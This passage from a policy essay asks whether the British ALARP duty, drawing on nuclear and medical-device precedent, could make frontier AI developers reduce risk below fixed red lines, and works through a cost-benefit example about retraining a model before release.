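The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) general enforcement gives companies some reason to expect punishment if they neglect a risk that is already below a limit. Its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and it receives over 40,000 reports of problems a year from workers, the public and others. But its most common enforcement action is to give advice and write to the company. The convictions also cover every kind of safety offence, so they don't show how often courts punish companies for neglecting a risk of this kind. A rule that nobody may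 release a model without permission would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone.

### How the duty fares against each claim

Under the duty, developers cannot stop reducing risk once they are under the line, and the record of British nuclear operators suggests that the duty can change behaviour. Critics of the American plan to drop ALARA use the same reasoning. *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* (Frazin, 2026) quotes a warning that doses could rise "all the way up to regulatory limits" without any penalty from the NRC.

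The duty is a weaker answer to the claim that regulators watch only the red line. It gives inspectors a reason to look further but cannot make them do so. Requiring a safety case before release would help, because the regulator would have to consider the developer's safeguards to reach a decision.

The content of the safety case matters too. A regulator that accepted safety cases based on clean test results, the kind Feakins and colleagues criticise, would require more paperwork but would still only be checking whether a red line had been crossed.

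The hardest claim to answer is that people assume whatever is not forbidden is approved. The duty makes permission conditional, but most people will notice only that the product is legal. A regulator's permission might even strengthen the impression of approval, since an official body has examined the system and allowed it.

### A new stopping point lower down

Developers might shift their attention to the bottom of the tolerable region and stop there. Something similar has happened in nuclear power, where Fingleton found that operators aim for ONR's objectives.

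The law partly answers the objection, because the duty to reduce risk continues in the broadly acceptable region. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), inspectors may leave an operator in that region alone if a further measure would reduce the risk only slightly. On that wording, inspectors could still intervene if an operator ignored a cheap way to remove most of its remaining risk.

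A better reply is that the new stopping point is much safer than the old one, so a developer that reduced risk that far and then stopped would have done most of what the critics wanted.

This reply fails if the boundary is gradually raised, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for that. A British regulator can relax its boundaries as well as tighten them, as ONR now proposes to do for public exposure. An AI law could let the regulator lower the boundary by itself but require a vote of the legislature to raise it.

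### Does "tolerable" sound like approval?

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, but the distinction may not comfort the people who bear it. HSE acknowledged in 1992 that once society regulates a risk, the individuals who face it no longer make the decision. It gave the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits.

The weighing of costs below the limit doesn't correct this. It compares the cost of a measure with the harm prevented, without asking whether the people at risk gain anything from the activity. Koessler and colleagues note that every criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, such as utility, fairness or human rights, although people rarely state it. By that reasoning, ALARP leans towards utility with a bias in favour of safety, and the fixed limit above it provides some fairness to individuals.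 (Koessler and colleagues do not classify ALARP this way themselves.)

For AI, it also matters who makes the judgement. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that decisions about acceptable risks to people's rights are political as well as technical, and that a company's engineers have no special authority to make them before a product is in use. They want regulators and the people affected to take part.

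Defenders of the duty can reply that a bare prohibition conveys at least as much approval of the practices it leaves alone, because nobody has to say anything about them. Under an enforced duty, the regulator could publish the remaining risk, who bears it, and what would lead it to withdraw permission, which would make it harder to mistake "tolerable" for "fine".

The reply depends on publication, though, and Melchers's complaint that the public has too little chance to scrutinise ALARP decisions would apply to AI companies too. The reply also doesn't address the concerns of people who object to the activity itself, such as opponents of police facial recognition.

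### Cost as an excuse

"Reasonably practicable" lets a company refuse a safeguard because of its cost. An alternative is to forbid companies from considering cost at all, and Europe has tried something close to this with medical devices.

European law requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that in 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated this phrase as similar to ALARP. The standard-setters then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks without "room for economic considerations".

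The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Assessors came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible, although "state of the art" seems to mean little more than current good practice. Companies still weighed costs, but the stricter wording gave them a reason to hide the calculation.

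The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used the same wording, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against it. They wrote that an AI developer can always add one more measure, so the developer needs a principled reason to stop. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final Act adopted Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably" before "judged".

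An open calculation is only better than a hidden one if somebody challenges it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that commercial developers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. British practice has some other defences against this besides the burden of proof and the gross disproportion test. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the files of a pipeline industry body, lets a company count only the costs necessary to reduce the risk, so it cannot price a "deluxe" version of a safeguard and then reject the safeguard as too expensive.

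The checklist also deals with uncertain estimates. If the inputs to a calculation could be wrong by a factor of three, a company that has not already used the most cautious figures cannot convincingly reject a measure because its ratio of cost to benefit slightly exceeds the gross disproportion factor. The ratio would have to be more than three times the factor. HSE (2025) said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

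#### Can a developer count the cost of falling behind its rivals?

AI developers would probably argue that the main cost of a slow safeguard is the customers they lose to faster competitors. British guidance doesn't clearly settle whether this loss counts as a cost. A nuclear operator may include lost profit, and a developer could describe its lost customers that way. But under UKOPA's checklist, if a measure stops production, only the production lost during the delay counts. The checklist mentions market share only as something a company could lose after a major accident.

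A good reason to exclude most of this loss is that counting it in full would make safeguards seem most expensive where competition was fiercest, so the duty would be weakest where developers were most tempted to cut corners. A developer could also cite a rival's carelessness as a reason for its own. ONR holds all operators to the same standard regardless of size, resources or influence, and the same principle could apply to a company's competitive position. This extension to AI is an inference, and developers would contest it.

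Developers also make a more public-spirited version of the argument, that the world would be less safe if a careful company fell behind. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not promising to pause alone. It might be true, but it concerns risks from other companies, which an operator may not normally include in an ALARP calculation. ONR likewise leaves national defence out of its decisions. If a government thought that national security required a quicker release, ministers could take responsibility for that decision without involving the developer's safety case.

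### Rules are clearer than duties

A company can check whether it has crossed a fixed line, but it cannot be sure that a regulator will agree about what is reasonable. HSE acknowledges this drawback in *ALARP "at a glance"*, since ALARP requires both companies and inspectors to exercise judgement. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says that ALARA was "a fair idea" but created ambiguity. Uncertainty led nuclear companies to do more, but an AI developer in a hurry might take it as permission to do less.

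Fixed thresholds also make unacceptable risks harder to rationalise. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that defines unacceptable risk in advance cannot so easily decide, once it has a product to sell, that the risk is fine. A company making an ALARP judgement shortly before a release would face that temptation.

British law reduces the uncertainty by attaching rules to the duty. A company that follows one of HSE's approved codes of practice has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. If HSE prosecutes a company that did not follow the code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied in some other way. Most companies can therefore follow a rule, but a company with a better method may use that instead.

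The duty also adapts more easily than a fixed rule. Scientists had already established that fumes from welding stainless steel can cause cancer, and in 2018 cancer researchers published evidence that fumes from welding ordinary mild steel can too. HSE issued a safety alert, updated its guidance and sent inspectors to check. Employers already had a general duty to control the risk, so HSE could raise its expectations without asking Parliament for a ban.

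Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They criticise a proposal to turn the arguments in safety cases into "hard standards", because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change as people learn more about it. This is a fair objection to freezing the whole safety case, but it is less persuasive against approved codes for individual safeguards, such as how to test a filter, because the regulator could revise those codes regularly.

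AI developers would still face more uncertainty than most British employers, because such codes hardly exist yet. The uncertainty would be hardest on small companies that could not afford specialists to argue with the regulator. Applying the duty first to the few developers that train the most capable models would limit the problem while the regulator and the industry worked out the first codes.

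### Could weighing costs weaken the line itself?

A regulator that routinely makes trade-offs below the line might start making them at the line too. Suppose a model slightly exceeds the limit on help with biological weapons but would also speed up vaccine research. Officials used to asking what is proportionate could easily end up making an exception.

In principle, British guidance from HSE and ONR does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino likewise argue that an AI system may still be too dangerous to use even if its developer has reduced the risk as far as is technically feasible.

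In practice, ONR is less strict and sometimes lets an operator continue above a non-statutory limit when no reasonably practicable measure would help in the short term. It thus already applies the test designed for the tolerable region to some risks in the intolerable region.

This flexibility makes sense for a decaying store of nuclear waste, which stays dangerous even if everyone stops work. An unreleased AI model is different, because the developer can leave it on a secure server or delete it. A law could therefore ban the release of models above the line without letting the regulator make exceptions. The legislature would have to vote in public for any exception. Models that people have already downloaded are more like the waste store, so the regulator would need some discretion over those.

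### Nuclear operators and AI developers have different incentives

The strongest reason to doubt that the British record would carry over to AI is that many nuclear operators face little competition, so they have had little reason to resist spending. Fingleton's interim report for the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) described "a culture of risk aversion and reluctance to challenge and debate".

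An AI developer has much more to gain from challenging its regulator than a nuclear operator does. It competes to release the best model first, and its investors lose money if it waits. The same duty that led nuclear operators to spend too much could therefore lead AI developers to argue for spending as little as possible. This is an inference from their incentives, since no country has yet imposed such a duty on developers of the most capable models.

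The effect would probably differ between safeguards. Nuclear companies often added measures because that was easier than arguing with ONR. An AI developer under time pressure might do the same if a filter took a week to install and a dispute took a month, even if the filter was expensive. It would fight hardest against longer testing, retraining and gradual release, because these would delay it. An enforced duty might therefore be more effective at getting developers to adopt expensive safeguards than time-consuming ones.

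Oil companies also lose income when they stop work, but the oil they don't extract today is still in the ground next year. Under UKOPA's checklist, most of the interrupted production is therefore treated as deferred, and the company can count little more than the interest on it as a cost. An AI model, by contrast, loses value during a delay because competitors keep releasing better ones. AI developers would therefore have a stronger case than oil companies that delay costs them real money, but also more reason to exaggerate the cost.

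Competition could sometimes help the regulator. A developer that had already adopted a slow but effective safeguard would want its rivals to have to do the same, and could tell the regulator how well the safeguard worked and how long it took. Applying the duty to every major developer at once would also remove much of the advantage of skipping a safeguard, at least within one country. Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to companies of this size. In Britain, fines should reflect how much the offender can pay.

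### A safeguard that delays release by three months

Suppose a red line prohibits any model that raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack by 25 percentage points or more. A new model raises it by 23 points. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain part of the model, which would cut the increase to 8 points but delay release by three months. The 25-point limit comes from the Berkeley paper, and the other figures are invented.

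| Regime | What the developer must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare red line | The increase is below 25 points | Immediate release without retraining |
| Tiered policy | It has the safeguards listed for this tier | Immediate release, unless the list includes retraining |
| Enforced ALARP duty | Retraining would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents | Retraining first, or a restricted release in the meantime |

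A strict regulator might also stop the model under the line alone, if it allowed for error in the test. With a result of 23 points, the true figure could easily be above 25. But if the measurement were precise, the line alone would give the developer no reason to wait.

A tiered policy does better only if whoever wrote it thought of the right safeguard in advance. If the tier requires a filter and secure storage, the developer can provide both and release the model on time, without anyone having to ask whether retraining would be worth the delay.

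The outcome under the ALARP duty depends on the answer to that question. As in the earlier example of a filter, assume one attempted attack every five years and $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. Also assume that a newer model will replace this one in 15 months whatever happens, and that the developer's existing model gives novices no useful help.

harm if released now = 0.2 × 0.23 × $10 billion × 1.25 years = $575 million

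harm if released after retraining = 0.2 × 0.08 × $10 billion × 1 year = $160 million

The retraining would therefore prevent $415 million of expected harm.

On the other side, the developer expects the new model to earn $500 million a month. But it would keep selling its existing model during the delay, for $300 million a month, so it can count only the difference. Over three months that is $600 million, and the retraining itself costs another $20 million:

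proportion factor = $620 million ÷ $415 million ≈ 1.5

The developer would have to retrain the model. For a risk just under the line, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* would call for a disproportion factor of about 10, and even a factor of 2 would be enough to require retraining. But under the test of simple proportionality that Fingleton proposed for Britain, the developer could argue that the delay cost more than it was worth and release the model.

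The developer might reply that its rivals would use the three months to take customers permanently, costing it a further $5 billion. If the regulator accepted the whole amount, the factor would rise to about 13.5, above HSE's minimum of 10. But the developer's estimate of the harm could almost certainly be wrong by a factor of three, so it would still not have a convincing case under UKOPA's checklist. Its case would be much better if the regulator had chosen a factor of 3 instead of 10, so how the regulator treats lost customers could decide the case.

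Delay would also hurt people outside the company, such as researchers waiting for a better tool. UKOPA's checklist excludes costs that fall on anyone but the operator. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would count them, since a safeguard can make a system less useful. If people outside the company lost $1 billion of benefits, the factor would be about 3.9, so a duty with a threshold of 10 would still require retraining.

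The rate of attacks is the least well-supported number here. If attempts were a tenth as common, the retraining would prevent only $41.5 million of harm, and the factor would be about 15 without counting any lost customers. The developer would choose that estimate, and the regulator would probably choose a higher one. The burden of proof would then matter a great deal, because the developer would have to justify its low estimate.

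The two sides might agree on something between immediate release and a full delay. ONR accepts that an operator can sometimes adopt a quick, simple measure first and a more complete one later. The developer could offer the model to vetted laboratories while it retrained the public version. It could also propose using a quick filter permanently instead of retraining, arguing that retraining would add little once the filter was in place. HSE's approach makes that argument harder, because the developer would have to judge retraining from the same starting point as the filter, and do both if both were reasonably practicable.

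The regulator could also ask why the work had to cause any delay. Under UKOPA's checklist, a company that refuses a measure mainly because of lost production should show that better scheduling would not change the result. If the developer had begun its safety case before training, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, removing the dangerous material might have delayed it by only a few days.
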